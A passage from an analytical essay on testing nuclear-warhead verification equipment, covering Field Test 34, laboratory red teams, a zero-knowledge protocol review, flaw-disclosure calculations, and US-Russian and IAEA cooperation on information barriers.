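| 1 | Look at, measure and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| 2 | Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| 3 | Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| 4 | Also study X-rays | 95% | 62% | 112 |

The teams made 720 judgements and got 478 right, or 66%. At the lowest level of access they were right about half the time. Each batch held ten real weapons and eight fakes, so a team would have done better, scoring 56%, by calling everything real. Four-person teams did somewhat better than pairs, but the agency concluded that access mattered far more than team size. No team got a whole batch right, even with X-rays.

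The inspectors did much worse in the laboratories, where they had to confirm the amount and purity of the recovered uranium and plutonium. The plants' technicians rigged the tests. At Oak Ridge they used a remote control to make a mass spectrometer, which measures the proportions of different isotopes, overstate the share of uranium-235 by 2%. At Rocky Flats, while the inspectors watched, they substituted a chemical of a different strength from the one they had stated.

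The inspectors detected seven of 187 rigged operations, about 4%, most of them by luck. Three were detected because equipment that the technicians had modified malfunctioned. In another case, a technician unwittingly mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part of the spectrometer the night before. Three specialists employed by the Oak Ridge contractor then replaced the inspectors and detected none of 12 rigged operations.

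The 4% risk of exposure came mostly from a few early mistakes, which the staff corrected, and cheating became more successful as the test went on. The report calls 4% "a substantial risk for the evader", which would be true if each operation carried an independent 4% risk, because a host who rigged 48 operations would then have about an 84% chance of getting caught at least once. The report also concludes that inspectors are easy to deceive in a laboratory that the host controls, and it recommends that they do this work in one they control completely.

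Americans played both sides in the test. Defense Department officers inspected, the Commission's contractors cheated, and the Commission's own specialists counted the secrets revealed. This made it possible to use real weapons and good fakes and to record every leak, which no foreign team could have done. It also made the test less realistic. The inspectors knew American weapon design, as Soviet inspectors would not, but they also had less at stake. The planners ruled out deliberate harassment, and the report calls the tricks unsophisticated compared with others a host could use, so a real host would probably have cheated more effectively.

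*Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), an Atomic Energy Commission staff memorandum, says that staff had doubted the test's value from the start and still did. They argued that under the American proposal it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, provided that both countries handed over the agreed material. They also noted that X-rays revealed a great deal of design information without reliably exposing the fakes. But the Commission was responsible for protecting that information, so it had a reason to favour less access.

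The American government learned a lot about its own plants from Field Test 34, including that empty shipping containers could reveal the dimensions of the weapon parts they had held. The test's report recommended that Americans rehearse again, with the actual weapons and facilities, before any foreign inspection. These findings could not have reassured Moscow, because the report was secret, and even if Soviet officials had read it, they would have wondered what it left out.

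### One laboratory against another

A state with several laboratories can have one test another's work without revealing secrets to foreigners. American law requires this for the warheads themselves. Congress passed the requirement in December 2002 as part of the rules for a yearly report to the President and Congress on the condition of the nuclear stockpile. It was section 2525 of title 50 of the US Code and, according to CustomsMobile, is now in section 6117 of title 10.

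The text has two safeguards. The official copy on GovInfo provides for "dual validation" teams of weapons experts from a laboratory without lead responsibility for the warhead. Each team must have access to all the data from stockpile monitoring and underground tests, and it must do its own calculations and experiments. The second safeguard, which PocketLaw's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* also reproduces, requires the head of each national security laboratory to set up one or more red teams, each including experts from both of the other laboratories.

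The provision covers only warheads, but a government could easily copy it for verification equipment. Requiring members from both other laboratories makes it harder for the designers to fill the team with friends. The team's right to all the data matters just as much, because it stops the designers from choosing what the reviewers see. The main weakness is that the head of a laboratory appoints the team and uses it to help with the laboratory's own assessment.

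A less formal review in 2014 shows what outside specialists can add. That June, the researchers Glaser, Barak and Goldston had published a proposal for checking warheads without an electronic information barrier. It borrowed from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The method sends neutrons through an object and records the pattern on a grid of detectors. The host loads the detectors in advance with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would make. For example, if the two sides have agreed on a final count of 1,000 at every point, and a warhead would add 300 at one point and 800 at another, the host secretly preloads 700 at the first and 200 at the second. If the object matches, every point ends at about 1,000, and the inspector sees a uniform grid that reveals nothing about the warhead.

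A host could try to cheat by preparing a preload to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector waits until the host has prepared everything and then chooses which detector goes with which object. If one of two objects is fake, it has a 50% chance of being paired with the wrong detector and spoiling the grid. Five such rounds would have a 97% chance of exposing the fake.

Sandia brought together experts in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control for a day in September 2014 to look for weaknesses in a zero-knowledge protocol. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the results. The experts liked the inspector's late choice, which could also be useful with other kinds of measurement. But they found that the protocol shows only that the objects are alike, so every item could pass if all of them were equivalent to empty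 containers. The initialisation problem that Høibråten listed therefore remains, since the inspectors need one warhead that they already know is real. A conference paper on the same review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues), adds that inspectors would have to keep track of this reference warhead between visits.

The panel also found ways the system could leak information. Any result other than a uniform grid exposes part of the host's secret preload. A slight misalignment between object and detector would show the edges of components, and errors too faint to see in one measurement could accumulate over many. If the neutron source never switched on, the inspector would see the entire preload. Authentication was also difficult because inspectors would want to see the system reject a fake, but the rejection itself would leak information.

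As a partial remedy, Marleau and colleagues proposed pooling the counts from all the detectors so that nobody could tell which detector each count came from. They did not know whether variation in the counts might still reveal something. They also considered letting the host see the result first, but this would weaken the benefit of the inspector's choice. Because they reviewed a published paper rather than a device, they could not have found a hidden switch. But their review was cheap and came early enough for the designers to change the idea.

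One of the reviewers, MacArthur of Los Alamos, had taken part in an earlier red-teaming exercise that the proposal's authors organised. This gave the panel some inside knowledge but made it slightly less independent. The panel could publish everything because the idea was already public and no treaty depended on it. A laboratory that found a similar leak in a system in use under a treaty might not be free to publish it.

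### Who decides whether the rival is told

Suppose an American engineer discovers that a certain radio pulse makes the green-light box show green. She would report it to her managers, who would tell the department that pays for the work. The finding concerns nuclear weapons, so only people with the right clearances would see it. It would probably reach diplomats, who want a system that works, and military and intelligence officials, who might want to exploit the flaw or keep the option open. Someone well above the laboratory would decide whether to tell the rival. The engineer might never learn what was decided, and the rival wouldn't know about the flaw unless it was told.

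In Simmons's case the choice was fairly easy. The flaw threatened American secrets in American silos, and the United States could protect itself by changing the design or refusing it. The choice would have been harder if the treaty had also put American-built modules in Soviet silos, because the same flaw would then have given the United States a way to find Soviet missiles.

A state that finds a flaw does better to withhold it when *V* is greater than *pL*, where *V* is the value to the state of using the flaw, *p* is the chance that the rival finds it independently, and *L* is the loss the state would suffer if the rival used it. A state that says nothing expects to gain *V* − *pL*, whereas if it tells the rival, they fix the flaw together and neither gains.

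For example, suppose a state would gain *V* = 2 from using a flaw and lose *L* = 5 if its rival used it. The state can expect to gain by keeping quiet as long as *p*, the chance that the rival finds the flaw, is below 2/5, or 0.4. If *p* is 0.2, the state expects to gain 2 − 1 = 1. If *p* is 0.6, it expects to lose 1 and should tell the rival. Secrecy can benefit a state even when the rival's use of the flaw would hurt it more than twice as much as its own use would help.

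The threshold depends on what else the state can do and on what it wants.

| Assumption (*V* = 2, *L* = 5 unless stated) | Withholding pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| The simple case | 0.40 |
| The state loses its advantage if the rival finds the flaw too | 0.29 |
| Telling the rival costs the state 1, perhaps by revealing its methods | 0.60 |
| Knowing about the flaw lets the state watch for it, which halves *L* | 0.80 |
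| The state gets no benefit from using the flaw (*V* = 0) | Never pays |

The fourth row may be the most troubling. A state that knows how the box can be fooled is better able to catch its rival doing it, so it may have little to fear from keeping the flaw secret. The state in the last row has found a hiding flaw and intends to keep the agreement. It should disclose the flaw unless it thinks it might one day want to cheat. This row is less realistic for a leak flaw, since almost any state would like to know its rival's secrets.

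The chance of rediscovery also grows with time. If the rival has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in any one year, it has a 40% chance over ten years, which just reaches the threshold in the simple case. A state may therefore do better to report a flaw under a twenty-year agreement, even if it would keep the same flaw secret under a two-year one. This estimate is rough, because a rival that finds the flaw in the last year has little time left to use it.

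### How often two parties find the same flaw

Nobody has measured *p* for treaty equipment. The closest evidence concerns ordinary software, where governments also decide whether to disclose flaws that their agencies find. In the abstract of a 2017 paper, which Schneier presents in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, he, Trey Herr and Christopher Morris note that this decision partly depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw and use it maliciously. They estimated that independent parties found 15% to 20% of the flaws in their data at least twice within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of rediscovery would pass 40% in the third or fourth year.

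These figures are out of date, because language models have changed how people search for flaws. In April 2026 a contributor to oss-sec, a mailing list about open-source security, reported that several independent groups using such models were finding the same flaws during the embargo period, when discoverers keep a flaw secret while developers prepare a fix (oss-sec, 2026). Another contributor advised treating any flaw found with a language model as already public (Openwall, 2026).

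These are developers' impressions, and they don't give a rate. They also concern code that anyone can download. Far fewer people would examine a treaty device, which should lower *p*, but those few would include the rival's laboratory. If the two states followed the usual advice and gave each other the complete design, both could run the same kinds of tools on the same software. The chance that they would find the same flaws might be well above the older figures. With *V* at 2 and *L* at 5, a state that expected this should disclose what it found.

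A state might doubt that its rival will find the same flaw. Officials know what a flaw is worth to them but can only guess whether the rival will find it, and laboratory staff who are proud of a difficult discovery will tend to think that nobody else could have made it. A state with better tools than its rival would have some reason to think so. Hardware flaws may also be harder to rediscover than software flaws, because searching the shared documents won't reveal a component swapped in one particular box.

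Each state can make this calculation for the other, so it has reason to doubt even a skilful laboratory's clean report. In the earlier example, the strong team found 40 of the 50 flawed systems among 100. If its government kept half of these discoveries to itself, the rival would receive 80 systems with clean reports, and 30 of them would be flawed. The chance of a flaw behind a clean report would be about 38%, against 17% if the government disclosed everything, and not much better than the 44% for a gentle team. Unless some procedure makes both states disclose their findings at the same time, hiring better testers would do little to reassure the rival.

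## Testing by joint teams from both states

If engineers from both states look for flaws together, neither government has to take the other's word for the results. American and Russian weapons laboratories seemed well placed to try this, since they worked together on verification equipment from the mid-1990s until 2009.

"Joint" work can mean several things. In joint development, engineers from both states agree on a design and may build it together. In a joint demonstration, one state runs the equipment while the other watches, or they run it side by side. In a joint attack, engineers from both states try to defeat the equipment, and each side sees what the other tries. Two states can develop and demonstrate a system together for years without anyone trying to cheat it. The Americans and Russians did a good deal of joint development and demonstration, but the participants' published accounts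 describe no joint attack.

### How the laboratories came to work together

At a summit in January 1994, the presidents of the United States and Russia agreed to make the reduction of nuclear weapons transparent and irreversible, and experts from both countries began to work out how. That November, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, they demonstrated a measurement that used a narrow part of the gamma-ray spectrum to judge the grade of plutonium in a container.

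The experts could not agree on inspection procedures, and the governments could not agree on the legal terms for exchanging secrets. Bukharin and Luongo (1999) recount in *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* that the Russian government stopped all the discussions in autumn 1995. They list several causes, including Russia's presidential election, resistance from the Russian security service, and a lack of consistent attention from senior officials in Washington.

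The US Department of Energy then let its laboratories continue more quietly. In 1996 Sandia and the Russian weapons institute at Snezhinsk signed a contract worth about $400,000 to study together how to verify that a warhead had been dismantled. By 1998 the department was spending $10 million a year on such work. Because the subject was sensitive, the participants studied only hypothetical dismantlements, using computer models and a scaled-down mock-up.

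Most of this work was eventually done under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which the American energy secretary and the Russian minister of atomic energy signed in December 1994. It allowed specialists to exchange technical information about keeping warheads safe and secure. The two countries renewed it in 2000 and added warhead dismantlement in what one American participant called a deliberately ambiguous statement. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when the cooperation began, gathered the recollections of 22 participants from both countries in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*.

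The agreement paired American and Russian laboratories. Los Alamos worked on dismantlement with the institute at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. Sandia worked with VNIIA, an institute in Moscow, on keeping warheads safe in storage and transport. Livermore and the Snezhinsk institute took on emergency response and the handling of sensitive information.

The United States provided most of the money. The agreement called for Russia to pay a share, but its economy in the 1990s did not allow this. The Sarov institute still paid for some projects itself. Olga Vorontsova of that institute compared the unequal funding to the sword of Damocles. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, recalled that even modest American contracts were a great help at the time.

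Bukharin and Luongo report that one aim of the 1996 contract was to create informed advocates of verified dismantlement among Russia's weapons designers. This suited a programme that had to win over a sceptical ministry, but a red team needs people who would be pleased to find that the equipment fails. An advocate whose institute depends partly on the partner's contracts has two reasons not to look very hard for flaws.

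### Swapped monitors and advice on seals

In the most even-handed test, Sandia and VNIIA each sent the other a monitoring system to test. Sandia sent the T-1, an electronic seal with a fibre-optic loop, a motion detector and switches that react if someone tampers with its case. VNIIA sent AMIS, which Russian institutes and companies had designed to monitor a warhead inside its container. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said at Hecker's roundtable that the exchange proved that both systems worked and did similar jobs. He did not mention anyone trying to get into a container without setting off the alarm, so the exchange seems to have tested the systems' quality rather than their resistance to attack.

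Sandia and the Sarov institute also built a system for monitoring each other's storage rooms remotely. Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material* reports that they first put data from container sensors on the Internet, then equipped a room in each country with access controls and mock-up containers. For the last stage, planned for 2001, the Americans offered a vault at their Savannah River site that would hold significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. The mock-ups let the laboratories begin without risking secrets, but they also meant that nobody had anything to gain by fooling the sensors.

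In September 2006 Johnston gave a joint working group on seals the results of his team's work on 244 designs and a course in how to think like an attacker. He counted at least 105 ways to attack a seal, most of them in ten categories. In a backdoor attack, for instance, someone plants a defect in the seal before it is used. Other attackers corrupt the sealing process by applying the wrong seal or not fully closing the lid.

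It was remarkable that an American had come to Moscow to tell Russian specialists how seals fail, but his team had made the attacks alone, at Los Alamos. His slides give totals and categories without naming any seal the team defeated. In the same talk, he advises sponsors who want public credit for an assessment to release a "non-sensitive, statistical summary", and his own figures fit that description.

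The group was also working on a different problem from the one a treaty poses. According to Antonov, Weil and colleagues, it was helping to modernise seal programmes at Russian nuclear sites. At one of them, the Electrochemical Plant, American specialists from Oak Ridge took part in a trial of an upgraded programme for controlling and accounting for nuclear material. Such seals guard mainly against thieves and dishonest employees, whom both governments want to stop. Under a treaty, the suspect is the host government, so advice on defeating seals would help the party the seals are meant to catch.

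### The 2000 demonstration at Los Alamos

In August 2000 Los Alamos showed Russian experts a system much like the green-light box. It measured a classified plutonium component of a real warhead, and the visitors learned only whether the component passed each of six tests, which Bukharin lists:

- The gamma-ray detector finds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapon-grade material.
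- The mass of plutonium is above 500 grams.
- Less than 10% of the plutonium is oxide.
- The last chemical separation of the plutonium took place before 1 January 1997.
- Eight sets of neutron detectors around the object give readings within 15% of their average, which suggests that the object is symmetrical.

The designers had already dealt with the timing leak that Tolk later described. Their system always counted for the same time at the same distance, and it kept the measurement accurate by adjusting a tungsten iris that controlled how much radiation reached the detector. The width of the iris now depends on the source and can reveal the secret instead, so the inspecting side must not see the iris either.

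Bukharin thought the demonstration reflected a generally mature technology, but the system was not jointly developed. MacArthur and colleagues class it as "host-driven", meaning that the host designs, builds and certifies the equipment, then gives the inspecting side an often very constrained chance to authenticate it. The Americans ran their own box on their own component in an American laboratory. A Russian visitor could see that the idea was workable, but had no independent way to know what the container held or whether the software included a hidden switch.

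Bukharin adds that Russian institutes evaluated American technologies for use at Russian plants. The institutes would have had a motive to look for leaks, because their own secrets would have been at stake. He doesn't say what the evaluations found.

### A Russian box for American inspectors

The most ambitious joint project was the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, trace it to a plan by the United States, Russia and the IAEA to put surplus weapons plutonium under international inspection. All three took part in the initial design. The United States paid for the system, and Russia's Sarov institute built it. Russia was therefore the host, and the Americans acted as inspectors who would have to trust Russian-built equipment.

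The AVNG had fewer tests than the system shown at Los Alamos. It checked whether plutonium was present, whether its mass was above 2 kilograms, and whether the isotope ratio was below 0.1. Its designers used a whole room as the enclosure instead of the shielded cabinets in American designs. They also relied more on software to control who could see what, which made authentication harder because software is so difficult to check.

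Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, describes the collaboration from the American side. In the early years the experts met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and exchanged e-mails freely, discussing everything from physics and statistics to engineering details. The Russian barrier closely resembled those the Americans had built in the 1990s. Luke attributed the similarity less to the cooperation than to both countries protecting the same kind of information.

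Luke also thought the project had been lucky in its terms of reference. Both sides assumed from the start that the system needed an information barrier, so the Russians never had to explain what a measurement might reveal. If the need for a barrier had been open to debate, he wrote, the Americans would not have been allowed into the discussion.

According to *Progress of the AVNG System*, the builders had nearly finished the system in 2005, but *AVNG system objectives and concept* dates the demonstration at Sarov to June 2009. Luke blames the delay partly on staff turnover and partly on budgets and policy makers. He concludes that adversaries can design a measurement system together, though it takes a great deal of work.

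The project did take authentication seriously. *AVNG authentication features*, written by American and Russian engineers, lists three measures: the inspecting side should understand how the system works and how it was built, the two sides should choose the order of measurements at random, and they should measure some unclassified items while the system displays more than lights. *AVNG system demonstration* explains that the system had two modes for this last purpose. Secure mode showed only red and green lights, while open mode, for material known to be unclassified, displayed the full results.

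Open mode is a good check on accuracy because the inspecting side can compare the readings with what it knows about the item, but it does little to reveal hidden switches, since a dishonest builder would write software that behaves correctly in that mode. Testing items in random order stops the host from programming a sequence of false answers in advance, but a technician who can see which item is on the table can still give a signal.

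Luke says that the Americans' main achievement in authentication was to insist on joint measurements of plutonium standards, objects whose contents both sides supposedly know. He grants that this was not ideal. One reason is that Russia also produced the test material, as Smith and MacArthur note. If the host makes both the box and the plutonium used to test it, a correct result shows mainly that the host's two products agree.

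MacArthur helped with the project, and he and his colleagues later wrote that it had explored some of the issues of joint development "rather than being a true joint development".

Britain and Norway came closer with their green-light prototypes, because each country knew the history of its own unit and could compare that unit with the other country's. They could be open partly because they were allies and Norway had no warheads to protect. Even so, the inspectors in their 2009 exercise skipped authentication.

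### Whether either side attacked the other's equipment

The American and Russian projects differ in how much of the work the two states shared.

| Project | Joint development | Joint demonstration or testing | Joint attack reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 and AMIS monitors, 1990s | Little: each state designed its own | Yes: each tested the other's | No |
| System for warhead plutonium, Los Alamos, 2000 | No: American design | Yes: Russians watched | No |
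| AVNG, Sarov, 2009 | Partly: shared design, Russian construction | Yes | No |

None of the 22 people at Hecker's roundtable mentions trying to defeat the other country's verification equipment, or having the other country try to defeat theirs, although they discuss the swap of monitors at some length. Even so, each state may well have attacked the other's devices in its own laboratory and kept the results secret.

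A good example of one side testing the other's work comes from outside arms control. In the early 1980s Alexander Pavlovskii, a Soviet weapons scientist, published impressive results for a generator driven by explosives, and the US Air Force asked Los Alamos to build a copy. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), Max Fowler recalls that at a 1983 conference Pavlovskii asked the American speaker some very embarrassing questions. Fowler interrupted to admit that Los Alamos had copied the generator to see whether it worked as well as Pavlovskii had claimed. The copy did better than the published figures in one respect and worse in another.

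Pavlovskii later teased the Americans for not simply ordering the device from him, so an unwelcome test need not end a relationship. But he had published the design, and a weak result embarrassed him at most. A flaw in a treaty device could do more harm by exposing a warhead design or hiding a violation.

### Six steps from design to measurement

Building together does not settle who has the last private look at the equipment. MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure for that in 2012. It has six steps:

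1. The two states develop the system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy. This guards against parts that only one side understands.
2. The host certifies several copies. Whichever one the inspecting side chooses later, the host has already checked it for leaks.
3. The inspecting side picks one certified copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take away. Both sides seal any others as spares. The host can't know in advance which copy is worth rigging.
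4. The inspecting side examines the copy it took away in its own laboratory, using any test it likes. The simplest is to see whether the copy matches the agreed drawings.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together in the host's building, which should catch faults and damage.
6. They use that copy for the real measurement.

The private examination is possible because the copy that goes home has never been near a warhead.

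How well the random choice works depends on the number of copies. Suppose the host certifies six copies and secretly rigs some of them, and the private examination always detects a rigged copy. The host succeeds if the inspecting side measures with a rigged copy and takes home only sound ones.

| Copies rigged, out of 6 | One taken home: host succeeds | One taken home: host caught | Three taken home: host succeeds | Three taken home: host caught |
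|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With one copy taken home, a host that rigs *k* of *n* copies succeeds with probability (*k*/*n*) × (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1). Taking more copies home makes the inspecting side far more likely to catch the host. But if the host rigs a single copy in a batch of six, the inspecting side has a one in six chance of measuring with it, however many others go home, and only a larger batch lowers that chance. MacArthur and colleagues say that the trade-off between confidence and cost needs more study, and that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

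The table also assumes a perfect examination. If the host puts the same hidden switch in all six copies, random choice makes no difference, and detection depends entirely on the inspecting side's laboratory. The gentle team from the earlier example, which finds 20% of serious flaws, would miss the switch four times out of five. Comparing copies with the drawings is even less likely to reveal a weakness in the joint design, because the drawings and both states' reference copies contain it too. So the procedure protects mainly against differences between copies, and each state's own laboratories have to search for flaws in the shared design.

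If the inspecting side finds a switch, the host may not believe it. The copy will have spent weeks in the rival's laboratory, and the host can claim that someone there installed the switch. The proposal has the inspecting side guard the copy on the way home, but it gives the host no way to watch the examination.

The inspecting side also now has a perfect replica of the system to study in private. It can search for leak flaws as well as hiding flaws, and it has no duty to report any it finds. The six steps do not mention this advantage.

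Custody is another weak point. The host must guard all the copies from certification onwards, which is easy in its own building. The inspecting side must ensure that nobody touches the chosen copy between selection and use, which MacArthur and colleagues call "extremely difficult" inside a host's facility. They turn to seals and tamper-evident enclosures, but Johnston's team had defeated many such devices, often in less than a minute.

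The natural way to run the joint tests in step 5 is to give the box a source whose contents are unknown to its designer and not programmed into it. But the sources would be kilograms of plutonium in the host's building, and MacArthur and colleagues could not think of a way to put one in the box without the host knowing which it was. A host with a hidden switch would therefore leave it off during the test. MacArthur and colleagues suggest an electronic pulse generator that imitates the detectors' signals, although this would not test the detectors themselves. They knew of no comprehensive study of which on-site tests a host could allow.

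MacArthur and colleagues consider only the case where both states are committed to the agreement. That assumption matters less for the random choice, which needs no goodwill and is useful only if the host might cheat. It matters a great deal for joint development. Committed engineers will listen to each other's worries and fix the flaws they find, but a state that plans to cheat could propose a component with a weakness only it understands, and its partner would then help build that weakness into every copy.

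### What engineers hold back in front of a rival

A joint attack would fill some of these gaps, since both states would see every attempt and neither could hide what the team found. But a good attack reveals a lot about the attacker. An American who fools a plutonium detector in front of Russian colleagues shows them how to fool it when American inspectors come to Russia. One who reads a faint signal from a cable shows them what American instruments can detect, and perhaps what American spies are doing elsewhere.

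Explaining a security concern to the other side can itself reveal secret information. When the two countries prepared to measure each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, Soviet specialists feared that the measuring cables would also pick up secret information from electromagnetic interference. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific leader of the Snezhinsk group, said at Hecker's roundtable that they at first struggled to explain the concern without disclosing the secret. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement didn't need.

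That case went well because the flaw was a leak. The state that noticed it was the one at risk, and had to raise it to get its rival's consent to add a filter. A host that finds a flaw it could use to hide something has no such reason to report it. Joint testing is therefore likely to be better at exposing leaks than at exposing ways to cheat.

The two states also keep somewhat different secrets. Bukharin notes that the United States declassified the isotopic make-up of its weapon-grade plutonium in 1964, while Russian law still protected the equivalent Russian figure. An American who noticed that a verification system revealed the isotope ratio might not think it worth reporting, and a Russian might be forbidden to explain why it mattered. Vorontsova divided information into three groups: information the two sides could never exchange, information only American and Russian specialists could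 share, and information anyone could know. A joint red team would have to avoid the first group, which is where many of the most damaging leaks would be.

A cautious joint attack could still be useful. Suppose each state's team would find 80% of serious flaws in private but only 40% with the rival in the room, because there it uses only the methods it is willing to show. If the two teams' misses are independent, together they find 64%. Of the 50 flawed systems in the earlier example, they catch 32 and pass 18. They also pass the 50 sound systems, so a system that passes has a 26% chance of being flawed.

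The 26% chance of a flaw is worse than the 17% for a strong private team whose government discloses everything, but better than the 38% that a rival faces if the government withholds half of its team's discoveries. Both states can also believe the 26% because both took part in the testing. The advantage disappears if the two teams hold back the same methods or share the same blind spots. Together they would then find only 40% of flaws, and the chance of a flaw would return to 38%.

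A joint session also can't force a state to reveal a flaw it already knows about. Its engineers can steer the group towards other parts of the system or let a promising line of attack drop. People who work together for years may also become reluctant to embarrass each other. Participants on both sides told Hecker that personal trust had made the cooperation possible, and Roger Hagengruber of Sandia listed respect and empathy for the Russians' situation as the first of his rules. These attitudes were decent, and probably necessary for joint development, but they are poor preparation for trying to catch a partner cheating.

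### Why the cooperation ended

The projects closest to verification were the first to run into trouble. In 1997 the American and Russian presidents agreed that their next arms treaty should cover the destruction of warheads. Bukharin and Luongo write that this drew the attention of political leaders and security officials to an obscure research programme. In November 1998 the Russian security services interrupted the dismantlement contracts, then slowed them while several government agencies reviewed the programme.

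The work recovered after the agreement's renewal in 2000, but it soon lost support again. Rodion Voznyuk of the Snezhinsk institute recalled that the authorities rejected a plan to model dismantlement on computers. They also turned down work on "transparency", which he said was hard to discuss in general terms for long. In 2003, politicians told his institute to sign no new contracts.

The agreement lapsed in 2005. The National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*, by a committee of American and Russian experts, discusses one well-known obstacle, the two governments' disagreement about how far to protect American contractors from liability for nuclear work in Russia. According to Vorontsova, the American side proposed two further documents in 2006, on liability and on intellectual property. The legal discussions took so long that the laboratories had no basis for new contracts,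 and they finished their remaining projects by 2009.

Participants disagree about what mattered most. Several of the Sandia veterans blame their own side for adding arms control, disarmament and other goals to a programme about warhead safety, and for bringing in laboratories that did not make weapons. Vorontsova thinks the original programme had reached its natural end, although she also mentions tighter security and Russian concern about the growing range of topics. All of them were looking back years later on work they had been proud of, so they may have been readier to blame officials and outsiders than the programme itself. But participants from both countries say the work became harder as it moved from keeping warheads safe, which both states wanted, towards letting each state check the other.

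The United States and Russia signed a new agreement on nuclear research in 2013 but put it on hold during the crisis over Ukraine, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015). A joint red team would face the same risk. It can work only while relations are good enough for engineers to cross the border, yet an agreement most needs credible testing when relations are bad.

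Paul White of Los Alamos told Hecker that neither government had ever used in practice the dismantlement techniques the laboratories developed. In Lab-to-Lab's *Nuclear Weapons*, part of an online history of the cooperation, White and David Nokes of Sandia wrote that the people who had built the contacts were retiring or had died, and that no new generation of experts was learning to work this way.

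## Testing by neutral third parties

A neutral tester has no warheads of its own, so it has no use for a flaw that would help hide them. In the earlier calculation, a state with no use for the flaw never gained by staying silent about it. A neutral tester likewise loses nothing by telling both governments on the same day. The other two arrangements lack this advantage, because a state's own laboratory leaves the decision to disclose to its government, and the members of a joint team keep their best methods from each other.

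A third party may still have some stake. An agency that expects to carry out the inspections will want the equipment approved, and its staff may be the kind of committed supporters whose wishful thinking worried Johnston and Warner. A flaw that leaks secret information would also be valuable to an employee whose country wanted nuclear weapons.

A third party has four other problems. It may lack the skill, since most people who know exactly what a warhead emits work for the states that own warheads. The law may forbid the host to show it the secrets that the equipment protects. It needs funding, and the obvious funders are the two governments whose equipment it tests. Either rival may also doubt that it is neutral. Solving one problem can make another worse. For example, a retired warhead designer would have the skill, but their nationality could cast doubt on their neutrality, and they would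 still owe a duty of secrecy to a former employer.

The United States and Russia came closest to relying on a third party in the Trilateral Initiative, a project they ran with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002 and the origin of the AVNG. The IAEA was to be the inspector rather than a red team working for both sides. But like a red team, it had to ask whether it could trust a device whose workings it could not see during the measurements that mattered.

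### What the IAEA was to check

The United States and Russia both had more plutonium and uranium from weapons than they needed, and the project was to work out how the IAEA could monitor the surplus permanently. Russia first proposed it, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021). The existing arrangements were not enough, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project from beginning to end. In 1993 the United States had placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring, but it could have withdrawn them at will.

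The parties had to decide how much the IAEA would verify. It could have accepted only material that the states had already converted to non-secret forms, which would have been safe but slow and expensive. It could also have followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties chose a middle option, in which the IAEA would accept plutonium in its secret weapon shapes but would not try to establish that the pieces came from warheads. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, the parties thought going further would put too many secrets at risk.

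This choice let the IAEA avoid the initialisation problem, because nobody claimed that any particular item was a weapon. The equipment had to apply only the AVNG's three tests, for the presence, grade and mass of plutonium, with a mass threshold agreed for each storage site.

The sampling plan still depended on trustworthy equipment. The working group assumed that a state that took back about 1% of the monitored material might be preparing a strategic change, so it planned its sampling around that figure. In a very large store where 1% of the containers are wrong, an inspector has to measure about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the measuring equipment contains a hidden switch, the inspector can measure every container and find nothing.

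### What the IAEA could not see

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons to help states without them acquire any. Shea argues that this logically covers the IAEA and any other multilateral body. So even an American government that wanted to be completely open could not have shown the agency how its warheads were made. The clause on assistance, as Mayhew quotes it, bars only help to states without nuclear weapons, so in that respect the two rivals were freer to show secrets to each other than to the neutral party. The information that Vorontsova thought only American and Russian specialists could share was closed to the IAEA.

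The working group first looked for an instrument that the IAEA could use freely because it could not pick up secrets. But every method the group considered, including those the agency already used elsewhere, would have revealed secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. The group therefore settled on an information barrier that outputs only pass or fail.

That output left the IAEA with no good way to test the box. Inspectors normally check an instrument against reference materials they have verified themselves. According to Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, the best source of these materials is the store being inspected. Here the inspector could not verify such a sample without learning its secrets, and non-secret samples might be quite unlike the secret material. American, Russian and IAEA specialists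 wrote the paper together and shared this view.

A dishonest builder could write software that behaved properly in open mode and cheated in secure mode. To guard against this, the specification for the AVNG isolated the measuring computers from the switches that set the mode, except through the power supply, so the software would have no direct way to detect the mode. Langner and colleagues thought this would assure the inspector that the equipment behaved the same in both modes.

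It would do so only if the software had no other way to detect a test. If the non-secret test samples are unlike the real stock, a rigged program could detect a test from the readings and give correct results until it measured the real plutonium. Samples more like the real stock would make this harder, but the IAEA couldn't have them.

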